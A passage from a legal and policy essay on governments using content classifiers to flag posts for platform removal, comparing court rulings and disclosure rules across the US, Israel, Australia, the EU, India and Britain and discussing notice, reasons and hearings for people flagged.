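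A referral produced by a classifier would often count as persuasion under these cases, because it would probably use polite standard wording and mention no penalty. A court would then consider who sent it, and a request from a regulator that can fine the platform is much more threatening than one from an office that studies racism.

The test is harder to apply when a government sends many requests. A platform that receives thousands a week may let software answer them, in which case nobody there is persuaded of anything. But the government may not have made a threat either, so a test that looks for threats could miss a system in which an official's request effectively decides the outcome.

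On the other hand, a classifier could help a speaker with the problem that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, but only if the speaker can get its records. The software can record the link, score and time of each referral, which the speaker could compare with the time of removal. Another flag would also be easier to predict, since the same version of the software should treat a similar post in much the same way.

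### The Israeli and Australian rulings on informal requests

Israel's Supreme Court considered government referrals in *Adalah v State Attorney's Office, Cyber Unit* (2021). The Cyber Unit, part of the state prosecution service, asked platforms to remove posts it considered both illegal and contrary to the platforms' terms. Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, argued that the unit had no statutory authority to do this and that it gave speakers no hearing.

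The court dismissed the petition. It accepted that the unit was performing a governmental act, which needs a source of authority, but found that source in the government's general residual power. Because that power cannot justify violating basic rights, the outcome depended heavily on the platforms' discretion. The court considered that the platforms made the final decision, and that the petitioners had not provided enough factual basis for finding that the unit itself had violated anyone's rights. It also encouraged the legislature to regulate the practice explicitly.

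This reasoning holds only to the extent that platforms have real discretion. If a company automatically grants requests from a government's classifier, the general power looks like a much weaker basis for sending them. Petitioners also have difficulty supplying the missing facts, because speakers often don't learn that an official was involved.

Australia's courts have given speakers more help. In late May 2024 Celine Baumgarten posted a video on X that named and criticised a teacher who had organised a "Queer Club" at a primary school. Somebody complained to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. An official there concluded that the post did not meet the legal definition of abuse, so the regulator could not order its removal, but the official still sent X a "complaint alert".

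She used X's portal for legal requests, such as court orders, and cited section 7 of the Online Safety Act as the legal basis. X blocked the post in Australia an hour and 13 minutes later and told Baumgarten it had done so to comply with local law. Instagram left the same post up.

In February 2025, an administrative tribunal held that it could review the alert. The regulator argued that the official never intended to issue a removal notice, so the tribunal had no decision to review. On 18 February 2026, in *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten*, the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the regulator's appeal. The judges accepted the tribunal's objective approach, which was to ask what the alert reasonably conveyed to X. The tribunal had found that it conveyed a legal requirement to remove the post. The tribunal's president added that he would have reached the same conclusion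 from the alert's text alone, without the details entered in X's form.

He was also concerned that if only valid notices were open to review, a speaker would, perversely, lose the right to challenge the regulator just when it had acted outside its powers. This was a practical worry, because the regulator was sending a few hundred alerts a year about the abuse of adults but had issued only three or four formal notices in the previous 12 months. One of its officials had agreed in evidence that staff wanted this post removed even though they could not legally force X to remove it.

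But a regulator can adapt to the ruling by changing the wording of its requests. Justice Horan noted that the result might differ if a request made clear that it was not a removal notice and imposed no legal requirement. He was also inclined to think that the regulator has power to make such requests, though he did not need to decide the point. eSafety has since changed its template to tell platforms that they need not take any specific action. This is better for platforms, but a speaker's post could still come down, and the tribunal could no longer be able to review the request. eSafety lists the case as finalised.

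In *Pintarich* (2018), an earlier Australian case, judges held that a computer-generated letter to a taxpayer was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. Boughey (2026), in *The Government is not the same as us*, argues that *Baumgarten* may soften that rule. If a recipient would reasonably take an automated message for an official decision, it may not matter that no human considered it. On this reading, a tribunal could review a message from a classifier that filled in X's legal form by itself and cited a statute, though no case has yet tested this.

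### When the score is already the decision

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar division of responsibility in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A German lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. When she asked SCHUFA to explain her score, it gave only a general outline of its method and argued that the lenders it supplied made the decisions.

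EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU Court of Justice held that an agency's calculation of a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise only the lender would have to explain the score, and it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

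An agency that sends classifier scores to platforms could face the same argument. If the platforms nearly always remove posts that score above 0.9, the score largely determines what is removed. The comparison is limited because SCHUFA scored people, whereas a content classifier scores posts, and losing one joke may not significantly affect its author. The argument would be stronger against a system that rated accounts or led to the suspension of a journalist's page. It is weak against OBERAXE or the German media authorities as long as their staff genuinely review each item before acting, because the processing is then not solely automated. Police work falls under a separate EU directive with a similar rule.

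Whether a chatbot's refusal has a significant effect depends partly on what the person was asking for. If a filter blocks someone's request to a government chatbot for an insulting poem, they lose very little. But if it blocks a woman's question about emergency housing because her description of her husband's violence scores high for violence, she may miss help that the law entitles her to. A court would probably consider whether she had another way to apply and whether the chatbot told her about it. A bare refusal might not count as a decision on her application, so she could lose the help and have no formal decision to appeal.

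### India's Sahyog portal

India's home ministry introduced Sahyog in October 2024 to send takedown notices to online companies. The notices rely on section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act, under which a platform loses its safe harbour if it fails to remove unlawful material after the government notifies it. The Act's separate blocking power, section 69A, requires a written order and review by a committee of senior officials.

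The Wire obtained the unpublished manual for platforms (2026) and described the version for state agencies in a second article (2026). An officer picks a platform from a menu, enters a link or uploads many at once, and selects one or more reasons why the material is unlawful. Supporting evidence is optional. The notice goes straight to the platform, which can comply, ask for more information or explain why it cannot comply. The officer then decides whether to accept the explanation.

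If the platform doesn't respond within 36 hours, it receives a notice demanding an explanation. Twelve hours later the officer can upload a first information report, the document that opens a criminal investigation in India. In February 2026 the government cut the deadline for removing content to three hours. Officials and companies can follow the requests on a dashboard, but the manuals don't list speakers as "stakeholders" or set out any independent review.

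X challenged the scheme in the Karnataka High Court, arguing that the government could order blocking only under section 69A. Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the challenge on 24 September 2025. According to LiveLaw's *Karnataka High Court Issues Notice To Centre On X Corp's Appeal* (2026), he held that section 79(3)(b) and the government's 2021 rules together give officials authority to require removal, separate from section 69A. He also held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech.

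The main dispute is whether section 79(3)(b) only sets a condition for the platform's immunity or gives officials the power to issue orders. If it sets a condition, a notice is a warning, and a court could later decide that the post was lawful and the platform was not liable for it. If it gives a power, a notice is close to a removal order, but without the safeguards of section 69A. The judge's reading helps speakers in one way, because it makes the notice plainly an act of the state. But under his ruling on free speech, X cannot invoke the right, and the Indian speakers who can may never see a notice, because the notices go to X.

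The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* accuses the court of "paying lip service" to the constitutional limits on restricting speech. The judge, however, considered the restrictions reasonable and called the portal "an instrument of public good". Speed also matters a great deal for some of the categories in the portal's manual, such as child abuse material and fraud.

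X appealed, and the High Court admitted the appeal on 10 March 2026 but has not ruled on it. The central government asked the Supreme Court to take over X's case and three related ones, and on 22 July the Supreme Court stayed all four, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. Kunal Kamra, the comedian who helped defeat the government's fact-checking rule, brought one of the four. Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die* reports that the Bombay High Court then adjourned his petition indefinitely. The stay therefore also delays a challenge by a speaker who can rely on the right to free speech, and the notices continue in the meantime.

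X told the court that it received 29,118 removal requests from the Indian government between January and June 2025 and complied with 26,641 (91.49%), according to South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government’s response on X Corp’s petition* (2026). These can't all be Sahyog notices. The government complains that X has not fully joined the portal, and in an affidavit reported by Deccan Herald it counts only 94 section 79 notices to X from 2024 to 2026, covering 1,160 links, so the two sides are evidently counting different things.

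Many of the requests may have been well founded, so a compliance rate above 90% doesn't prove coercion. But X was suing the government over this power at the time and had every reason to resist requests it thought it could safely refuse. The threat of losing liability protection seems to work without being carried out. A parliamentary committee found that no platform had ever lost that protection, according to ThePrint's *No platform’s ever lost safe harbour despite cases of delayed compliance* (2026). *Bantam Books* would be a natural case for an American court to cite here, but it doesn't bind Indian courts.

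The volume has grown since then. *Govt sought removal of 2.44 lakh URLs in five months* (Mishra, 2026) reports that government departments asked platforms to remove 244,000 items between March and July 2026, and that states made 82% of the requests. Business Today (2026) puts the total for the same months at nearly 300,000. *Blocked, never told why* (Surya and Usmani) reports that, by Meta's own count, the company restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 28,000 a year earlier.

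Meta may have applied a single notice to many copies of a post, or counted restrictions that no official had individually requested. The Wire relayed a report that Facebook and Instagram can now restrict content in India automatically and at scale based on local law. Indian officials deny that Meta blocks posts automatically in response to government requests. If the report is right, a person's post could be restricted because Meta's software matched it to a notice about someone else's post.

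Supervision within the government also looks uneven. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, describes two notices that police inspectors sent to X, which passed them on to the journalist Sachin Gupta. Gupta says senior officers in both districts told him they knew nothing about the notices.

There is no public evidence that a classifier feeds Sahyog. The manuals describe officers entering links, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court treated detection as something for the future. Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026) quotes the judges as expecting "much more" from the portal than it can do now.

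Police in Nagpur, India, use an AI tool called Garuda Drishti to classify posts by criteria that include religious sentiment, political activity and threats to important people. According to The Hitavada's *Takes flight Nagpur Police bolster social media monitoring* (2025), they also use it to seek takedowns under section 79, the provision that Sahyog notices rely on. The Week's *Maharashtra has access to world's best tech to curb cyber crime* (2025) reports the state's chief minister as saying that the tool had examined 30,000 posts and that platforms had removed 650 of them. He did not say how many of the 650 were unlawful.

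Police in Hyderabad launched a similar tool, SOCEYE, in May 2026. It rates posts as high, medium or low risk and helps officers escalate them to platforms, according to The Siasat Daily's *Hyderabad police launches AI tool ‘SOCEYE’ to tackle harmful online content* (2026).

Neither account mentions Sahyog. But connecting such a tool to the portal would take little engineering, since an authorised officer could save a list of flagged links and submit it by bulk upload. The officer would still have to select a reason, but the portal would not require the classifier's score or any other evidence that the posts were unlawful.

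## What the government must disclose about the system

If a post by a journalist in Nagpur disappears, she may have no way to tell whether police software flagged it. She could find out from the log for that post, but she can't ask for the log unless she knows the software exists. She also can't show that the software is unreliable unless somebody has measured its errors and published the result.

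Few disclosure laws mention content classifiers. The best-known court cases on secret scoring concern welfare fraud, teachers' jobs, a criminal sentence and a phone contract, so lawyers have to argue by analogy.

### What each item lets an outsider check

| Item | What an outsider can check with it | How much it helps people evade the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and supplier | Whether there is anything to ask about, and what it cost | Hardly at all |
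| Legal basis | Whether a statute covers this use | Not at all |
| Harm categories | Whether they are wider than the law behind them | A little |
| Labelling guide | How staff treat irony, quotation and other borderline cases | Somewhat |
| Error rates | How many flags are wrong, and whose posts they hit | A little, mainly by showing what the classifier misses |
| Threshold | Whether the authority accepted more wrong flags in order to miss less | Somewhat, if the weights are also public |
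| Keyword lists and followed accounts | Where officials choose to look | A lot |
| Training data | Whose examples and labels shaped the software | Somewhat |
| Weights | How the software scores any sentence the outsider types in | A lot |
| Log of one item | The score, the software version and what staff did next | A little, if only the person concerned receives it |

Published weights allow the most thorough tests, because a researcher can run thousands of sentences through the classifier and compare the scores. But the weights don't show how many real posts officials wrongly flagged last month. Only the authority can supply that number, and the researcher has to trust the authority's labels. The log connects the system to a particular person, so an authority shouldn't publish it.

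### What four governments have released

On 25 August 2023 someone asked Britain's technology department (DSIT) for documents on the scope of its Counter Disinformation Data Platform, the brief for building it and the contracts. DSIT's *The Counter Disinformation Data Project* (2024) lists 13 documents. The department released four in full and seven in part, and completely withheld the discovery report and the product operating model. In British government projects, a discovery report normally sets out the problem before anyone builds a solution. The two withheld documents were probably the most useful for understanding how the platform works.

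DSIT dates its answer 25 September 2024, but it put the page online in June 2024. The year is probably a misprint for 2023, since 25 September 2023 was exactly 20 working days after the request, the normal legal deadline.

The department relied on six exemptions. Some are routine, such as those for personal data and commercial secrets. It applied the broadest, for information whose release would harm the conduct of public affairs, to all but one of the 13 documents it listed, including three it describes as fully disclosed. It also refused to confirm or deny that it held anything further, citing national security and a separate exemption for the security services, so the requester can't know whether the list is complete.

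The public can find out who built the platform much more easily than what it looks for. The 87 pages that DSIT released are mostly about money and include a business case and contracts. Six of the 13 documents are contracts or contract changes with Faculty, the company that developed the Home Office's 2018 classifier. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement site, lists a further £2,344,378 to Faculty for a year's work on the platform from February 2024. Faculty was still developing its software in January 2026, according to a minister's written answer (Narayan 2026, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*).

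Departments sometimes release information after a requester challenges a refusal. In November 2025 the information regulator, the ICO (2025), decided a complaint about another request to DSIT. The department had first withheld a report on national security grounds, but released it with redactions while the regulator was investigating. The regulator upheld the redactions. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, describes another release containing information that a contract notice would not have revealed. In it, officials wrote that the disinformation platform could be "pivoted to focus on any priority area".

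In Germany, members of state parliaments have obtained much of the disclosure by questioning their governments. Thuringia's government first answered a question about KIVI mainly by pointing to a data-processing agreement, and gave details of the cloud provider and data transfers only after a second question. Specialists had already reported the Amazon details, as the Thüringer Landtag document acknowledges, but the second answer officially confirmed them.

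Asked about the legal basis, Thuringia's government cited a provision of the state's data protection act. But *Überwachung von Internetinhalten durch die Landesanstalt für Kommunikation (LFK) und andere Medienanstalten* (Klecker, 2026), an AfD question to the government of Baden-Württemberg, notes that the German states announced in June 2025 that they wanted to create a legal basis for the media authorities' use of AI. They sent draft rules to the European Commission that December. All the authorities had been using KIVI since 2022. General powers may well have been enough, but a court could reasonably ask why the states then thought they needed a specific rule.

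Parliamentary questions have two weaknesses. First, the government passes on what an independent media authority tells it, sometimes just a yes. When the members asked whether anyone had assessed the risks of sending data abroad, the government replied that the authority said this had been done, but attached no assessment. Second, someone has to want to ask the questions. AfD members asked the ones in Thuringia, Berlin, North Rhine-Westphalia and Baden-Württemberg, and much of what the public knows about KIVI is therefore due to one party's interest in it.

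Spain did better on definitions. OBERAXE's method note on FARO is dated 11 March 2025, the day OBERAXE presented the system. The note names the supplier and sets out 12 target groups, 16 kinds of triggering event and the procedure for human review. It gives no error rates, threshold or keywords. The public dashboard shows only the six target groups that attract the most messages.

Singapore has released the most material. GovTech offers the weights of the first LionGuard and three versions of its successor for download, along with the RabakBench test set, so outsiders can repeat some of the published tests. One released dataset matches in name and size the set of 2,100 comments that an OpenAI model rewrote as chatbot questions. Those comments make up about 8% of the training texts.

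Openness has so far tended to fall as the stakes rise, from Singapore's chatbot filter to Russia's blocking system.

### Information requests, registers and impact assessments

Freedom of information laws generally cover only information that an authority already holds, so an authority can comply fully and still know very little about its own classifier. The media authority for Berlin and Brandenburg, for example, has no breakdown of its KIVI finds to hand over. A legislature has to require authorities to measure their classifiers' errors as well as disclose them.

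Public registers are meant to provide information about government systems without anyone having to request it. Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish a description of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public (UK government, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*). The register held 125 records when the OECD described it in *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. The rule has some force because the government added it to the conditions for departments' digital spending (PublicTechnology, *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls*, 2025).

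A filter on a British government chatbot would probably need an entry in the register. The disinformation platform might not, because DSIT could argue that it only helps analysts read posts and that the analysts or a social media company make any later decision. Even if the platform met the test for inclusion, it could be exempt on national security grounds. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* also lets authorities withhold information that would prejudice law enforcement or allow people to game a process. DSIT is responsible for both the register and the platform, so it is in a slightly awkward position when judging whether the platform needs an entry.

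Canada requires more disclosure at an earlier stage. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, a federal department must complete an impact assessment before it starts using a system and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four levels. Higher levels carry stricter duties, such as having a human make the final decision. Departments must also test their data for unintended bias before launch, so there should be some evidence to request later.

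The directive covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. A classifier behind removal orders would clearly qualify, but a system that only produced monthly counts probably wouldn't. Referrals are harder to classify, because a department could say that the platform makes the decision. Departments also fill in the questionnaire about their own systems, and those that want to launch a system have a reason to answer optimistically.

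### Secret scores in court

The Dutch government kept SyRI secret because it feared that people would adjust their behaviour. The system looked for possible benefit, tax and labour fraud by combining data that public bodies held on residents, drawn from a list of 17 categories. It awarded points for each risk indicator and produced a potential hit when the total passed a threshold. Civil rights groups sued. The government told the judges that SyRI was a simple decision tree, but showed them neither the model nor the indicators, so they couldn't check this.

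The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify such a tool, but they could not see how the inspectorate had validated the model, or whether it picked out people because they were poor or had an immigrant background. That risk was real because officials had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods they considered problem areas. One of the claimants, Privacy First, notes that the government never appealed.

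The inspectorate's staff checked SyRI's hits for errors, but the court found this insufficient because the public did not know how they made the final selection. This matters for KIVI and FARO, whose operators also rely heavily on human review. By the court's reasoning, a government that wants human review to count as a safeguard should explain how its reviewers make decisions.

The SyRI judgment gives weaker support for publishing the software itself. The court declined to order the state to hand over the risk model, and it left open the possibility that other legal safeguards might make up for secrecy. SyRI also combined large amounts of personal data that people had not chosen to publish, so a judge could accept less openness for systems that read public posts.

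A federal court in Houston considered how secrecy affects a teacher who is about to lose her job. The city's school district rated teachers with SAS software that compared their pupils' test score growth with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its algorithm as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores, although he had far more access to the code than a teacher would get.

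An error in one teacher's score could also affect other teachers' scores, because each score depended on all the others. The district told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score, because it would have to pay to rerun the whole analysis and other teachers' results might change.

The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), held that these teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, and allowed their due process claim to proceed. It rejected their other claims, including that the ratings were unconstitutionally vague. The judge wrote that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with a secret algorithm that people cannot check, the remedy is to overturn the policy. He did not want SAS to lose its secrets. The district settled that October and agreed to stop using the method, according to American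 School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*.

LionGuard 2 would do fairly well on the Houston test because outsiders can reproduce its scores, while FARO would do badly because Séntisis owns the language technology. But the teachers won because they had a legally protected interest in their jobs. A speaker would first have to show that the government had taken something from her, which is difficult when it only sent a referral.

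In *State v Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court (2016) upheld a sentence even though the company that made COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, would not reveal how it weighed the factors. COMPAS had rated Eric Loomis as high risk, and the judge mentioned this when he refused probation. Loomis had the same report as the judge and could check 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, and the judge had given other reasons for the sentence. The justices were unanimous, although the program's developer had said that he didn't design it for sentencing (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016).

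The court did bar judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required each report to include a warning to the judge that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest the scores overrate the risk from minority offenders, and that nobody has validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

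The right to check inputs would do little for the author of a flagged post, because she already knows what her post says. Loomis could have used that right to find a wrong number of arrests in his file, but her complaint is about how the software weighed her words, and the Wisconsin court allowed the company to keep its weighting secret. The warnings the court required are easier to adapt. An authority could show its reviewers, next to each flag, how often staff had rejected similar flags.

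The two American cases can be reconciled because the score carried different weight in each. In Houston it practically decided who was at risk of dismissal, while in Wisconsin it was one factor among several. An authority whose staff confirm nearly every flag would be much closer to Houston, even if its manual requires human judgement.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

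An Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, found she wasn't creditworthy enough. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested, if anything, that her credit was good. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

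The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that a credit agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be short and intelligible. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. For a flagged post, an authority could say that the score would have stayed below the threshold without a particular phrase.

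The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company making this claim must show the information to the data protection regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied people information when it involved trade secrets. In Spain, Séntisis's ownership of FARO's language technology would therefore not by itself justify refusing an explanation, at least where the right to one applies.

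The ruling often won't apply, because it concerns decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and German and Spanish staff review items before acting on them. This gives authorities an odd incentive to add a human reviewer, since they can then owe the speaker less explanation of the software. The *SCHUFA* ruling limits this incentive, because a score can itself count as the decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily.

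People can still ask for a copy of their personal data even when no automated decision is involved. A hate label that FARO attached to a post under someone's real name would probably count as personal data, because the EU court treats information that an organisation generates about a person as that person's data. The speaker could then at least see the label and dispute it, though national law can restrict access.

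### Whether disclosure helps people evade detection

DSIT gave much the same reason as the Dutch government for withholding documents, arguing that hostile actors could use details of the platform's capabilities to refine their techniques. This is a serious argument when the actor is a foreign state that runs organised campaigns and has people to study the documents, but it is weaker when the actor is someone who posts abuse from a phone after a football match.

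The objection also conflates compliance with evasion. Someone who stops inciting violence after reading that it is prohibited has obeyed the law, while someone who learns which words the software searches for and picks others is still doing the harm. Publishing the legal basis and the categories mostly encourages compliance, but publishing current keyword lists or weights makes evasion much easier because people can test a message privately before they post it.

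GovTech could accept that risk because someone who gets past a chatbot filter usually gets little more than an answer the government didn't want the chatbot to give. But it would be reckless to publish the weights of a classifier that searches for child abuse images.

People whose lawful posts a classifier flags need to know how often its flags are wrong. Details about what it misses, for example that it works poorly in a particular language, help people who want to avoid detection. An authority could publish the share of wrong flags in detail, including for each group, and report misses only as an overall figure, which would give evaders very little useful information.

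Some information also needs to stay secret only for a time. An authority could publish keyword lists after it has replaced them, and researchers could then check whether officials had scrutinized one political camp more closely than another.

Confidential access mostly answers the objection that disclosing weights, thresholds and current keyword lists would help people spread propaganda. EU trade secrets law lets a court limit sensitive documents to a few people, as long as they include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. The Dutch government might have done better in the SyRI case if it had given the judges something they could verify, even in private. But access must include enough to run the system. In the Houston case, the expert saw a good deal of code and still couldn't reproduce a single teacher's score.

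For the other items, confidential access is a poor substitute for publication. A court sees the file only if somebody sues, and people can't sue over a system they have never heard of. An auditor could look without waiting for a lawsuit, but voters would still need to see the categories and the labelling guide to judge whether the government should be counting support for deportations as hate.

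## Notice, reasons and a hearing for the person flagged

An auditor can improve a classifier, but someone whose post has been removed needs an official to review that post. Legal systems roughly agree on what a fair procedure includes. The authority tells the person what it has done or plans to do, explains why, and lets her respond. Someone with the power to change the outcome then considers her response. If she is right, the authority restores the post and may compensate her.

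All of this depends on the authority telling the person it flagged, but often it tells only the platform. Jyoti Yadav, one of the Indian creators who lost videos in July 2026, received a notice that named no agency. Someone who gets such a notice may try to show the platform that she followed its rules, when the complaint came from an official who thinks she broke the law. If the platform shows the post to fewer people instead of removing it, she may hear nothing at all. Her readers probably can't warn her either. Nahmias and Perel point out that platforms choose different content for each user, so people who don't see a post can't tell whether the platform removed it or left it out because it seemed unlikely to interest them.

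Telling the person flagged would be fairly easy. The authority has the link and could attach a short notice for the platform to forward, without learning who she is. Police sometimes have a good reason to delay the notice, for example if it would prompt a suspect to destroy evidence, but that doesn't justify keeping the removal secret permanently.

The person who hears the appeal also needs the power to change the decision. In Idaho, disabled people could appeal to a hearing officer when the state limited their care budgets. But according to *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a ruling of the US District Court for the District of Idaho, the officer could not change a budget, only uphold the refusal or send the case back to the manager who had made it. An appeal body that could only ask a platform to reconsider would have much the same weakness.

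### The balancing test in Mathews v Eldridge

American courts use a test from a disability benefits case to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. In 1972 a state agency concluded from a questionnaire and medical reports that George Eldridge was no longer disabled. He could reply in writing before his payments stopped, but he would get a hearing only afterwards, and people in his position waited more than a year for a decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that this procedure was enough.

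The court weighed Eldridge's private interest in the payments, and the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly end them, against the public interest, including the cost of more hearings. It also considered how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error. Eldridge would receive full back pay if he won, and most of the evidence came from doctors, who can explain themselves well in writing. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v Kelly*, the court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because people might have nothing to live on while they waited.

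The two sides in *Mathews* also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6%, which covered only people who kept appealing after the agency reconsidered their cases. The government cited 3.3%, which covered everyone but left out mistakes the agency corrected early. The court thought such numbers relevant but not decisive. An authority with a classifier would prefer the lower kind of figure, but it means very little if most speakers don't know there is anything to appeal.

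The test applies only when the government takes away someone's liberty or property, so a speaker would first have to show that the removal was an act of the state. Suppose she can. On Thursday she posts a lawful video inviting people to a Saturday protest outside a centre for asylum seekers. Software flags it as incitement, and an official orders its removal.

Her interest is in reaching people before Saturday. Eldridge could be repaid later in a single payment, but restoring her video in March wouldn't give her back that audience. The risk of error is high because the meaning of the video depends on context, and she can best explain that context, so letting her reply would help a lot. The drawback for the public is that the video stays up for a few more hours. That could be serious if the video called for violence, and in an emergency an official might reasonably take it down at once and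 go to a judge the next morning. Otherwise, she should be able to respond before the video is taken down.

Suppose software flags an image as child abuse. If the flag is right, every viewing harms the child again, and a hearing before removal would leave the image online and warn the person who posted it. If the flag is wrong, that person usually loses little by waiting a few days to get one picture back. Errors are fairly unlikely when the software matches a known image and more likely when it judges a new one, but what the person could add at a hearing rarely justifies leaving the image up in the meantime. It is therefore fair to remove the image first and hold the hearing afterwards, provided the hearing takes place.

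That reasoning applies to taking the image down but not to everything that may follow. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photographs, the company closed his account and the police investigated him. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that the police had cleared him but that Google still refused to restore the account, which held years of his email and photographs. A state that acted on such a flag could do more damage than a private company like Google. A later hearing is a much better remedy for the removal of a picture than for a search of someone's home or a report to their employer.

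### Freedman v Maryland and censorship before a court decision

American law adds stricter rules to this balancing when speech is involved. Maryland once required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. A Baltimore exhibitor showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it, and the state convicted him, although it conceded that the board would have approved the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the system lacked safeguards.

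Under *Freedman*, the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either approve the film or go to court to stop it. Any ban before the court rules may only preserve the status quo and must be as short as possible, and the court must decide promptly. In the one reported Maryland case that gave dates, the exhibitor waited four months for a first ruling and six to win the case. Three years after *Freedman*, the US Supreme Court rejected a Chicago scheme that allowed 50 to 57 days before the city had to go to court.

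The court gave two reasons that apply closely to state classifiers. It thought a censor may care less about free expression than a judge does, because the censor's job is to censor, and it noted that Maryland's appeals court had reversed the board in every reported case. It also doubted that anyone would sue. A cinema might not think a single film was worth a lawsuit, and the distributor could still show it in most other states. A platform has even less reason to sue over one post among billions.

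A government filter that blocks uploads above a threshold stops speech before publication, as Maryland's board did, but faster. To satisfy *Freedman*, the authority would have to take disputed blocks to court quickly and prove its case there, and a score of 0.9 would be weak evidence. India's removal requests averaged about 1,600 a day between March and July 2026, and no court could hear that many cases. That volume is at least as good a reason to block fewer posts as to relax the safeguards, though governments may use it to argue for relaxing them.

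These safeguards are needed even when the target is child abuse material. A Pennsylvania law let prosecutors obtain orders against internet providers if a judge found probable cause that a site carried such material, without hearing from the publisher. Officials mostly sent providers informal notices instead. In *Center for Democracy & Technology v Pappert* (2004), a federal court struck the law down, partly because its procedures were weak. Providers trying to block fewer than 400 sites had also blocked more than a million innocent ones that shared their addresses, and the owners of those sites had no chance to object.

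### The duty to hear people in Britain and the EU

English judges required hearings long before human rights treaties existed. In *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863), a local board demolished a half-built house because the builder had not given the required notice. The statute had no provision for a hearing, but the court held that the board should have listened to him first.

In 2009 the UK Treasury ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with an Iranian bank that it linked to Iran's nuclear programme. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013), most of the UK Supreme Court's judges held that the Treasury should have given the bank a chance to respond before making the order, since nothing made that impractical. By the same logic, a regulator should normally hear from the speaker before ordering a platform to remove a post, even though the order is addressed to the platform.

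English law has no general duty to give reasons. But in *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that prisoners serving life sentences were entitled to know why the minister had set their minimum terms. It also held that people usually can't answer the case against them without knowing its gist. Exceptions to the rule are now so common that an authority would take a considerable legal risk by removing someone's post without explanation.

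EU law requires national authorities to hear people before taking a decision against them under EU rules, even if the legislation does not mention a hearing. *Kadi* (2008), a case about freezing the assets of suspected terrorists, allows an exception where a warning would defeat the purpose, but the authority must give its reasons soon afterwards. That exception fits the abuse image better than the protest video. In *G and R* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that failing to hear someone invalidates a decision only if a hearing might have led to a different result. Speakers can often meet that condition when the dispute is about irony or context, because their explanation might well have changed the official's mind.

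### What counts as a reason when the evidence is a score

A classifier's score is a reason for an official to read a post, but not an explanation of why the post is unlawful.

Idaho's notices about Medicaid budget cuts show that a notice can look informative without adequately explaining a decision. An early version listed factors that might have lowered a person's budget. *On Medicaid cuts* (2014), from The Spokesman-Review, quotes Judge Lynn Winmill's objection that the notice didn't explain "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget". A later version let the assessor tick a box stating that she had "observed or verified" a change. The judge rejected that too, because an assessor could tick the box after relying on someone else's comments without revealing them. A notice saying "A trained reviewer has confirmed this flag" would also fail to show what the reviewer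 relied on.

To give sufficient reasons, the official must identify the post, the passage and the legal rule, and explain how he read the passage. He must also answer the obvious defence. If the speaker appears to be quoting a slur to condemn it, for example, he should explain why he thinks she isn't. An official who can't give these reasons probably shouldn't remove the post. The speaker also needs to know that software flagged the post, since that may help her explain any mistake.

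If nobody reviews the flag, the authority could still give the kind of explanation that the EU court suggested in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, such as telling the speaker that the software would have passed her post without the word "invasion". She would then know what triggered the flag, but not why using the word was illegal.

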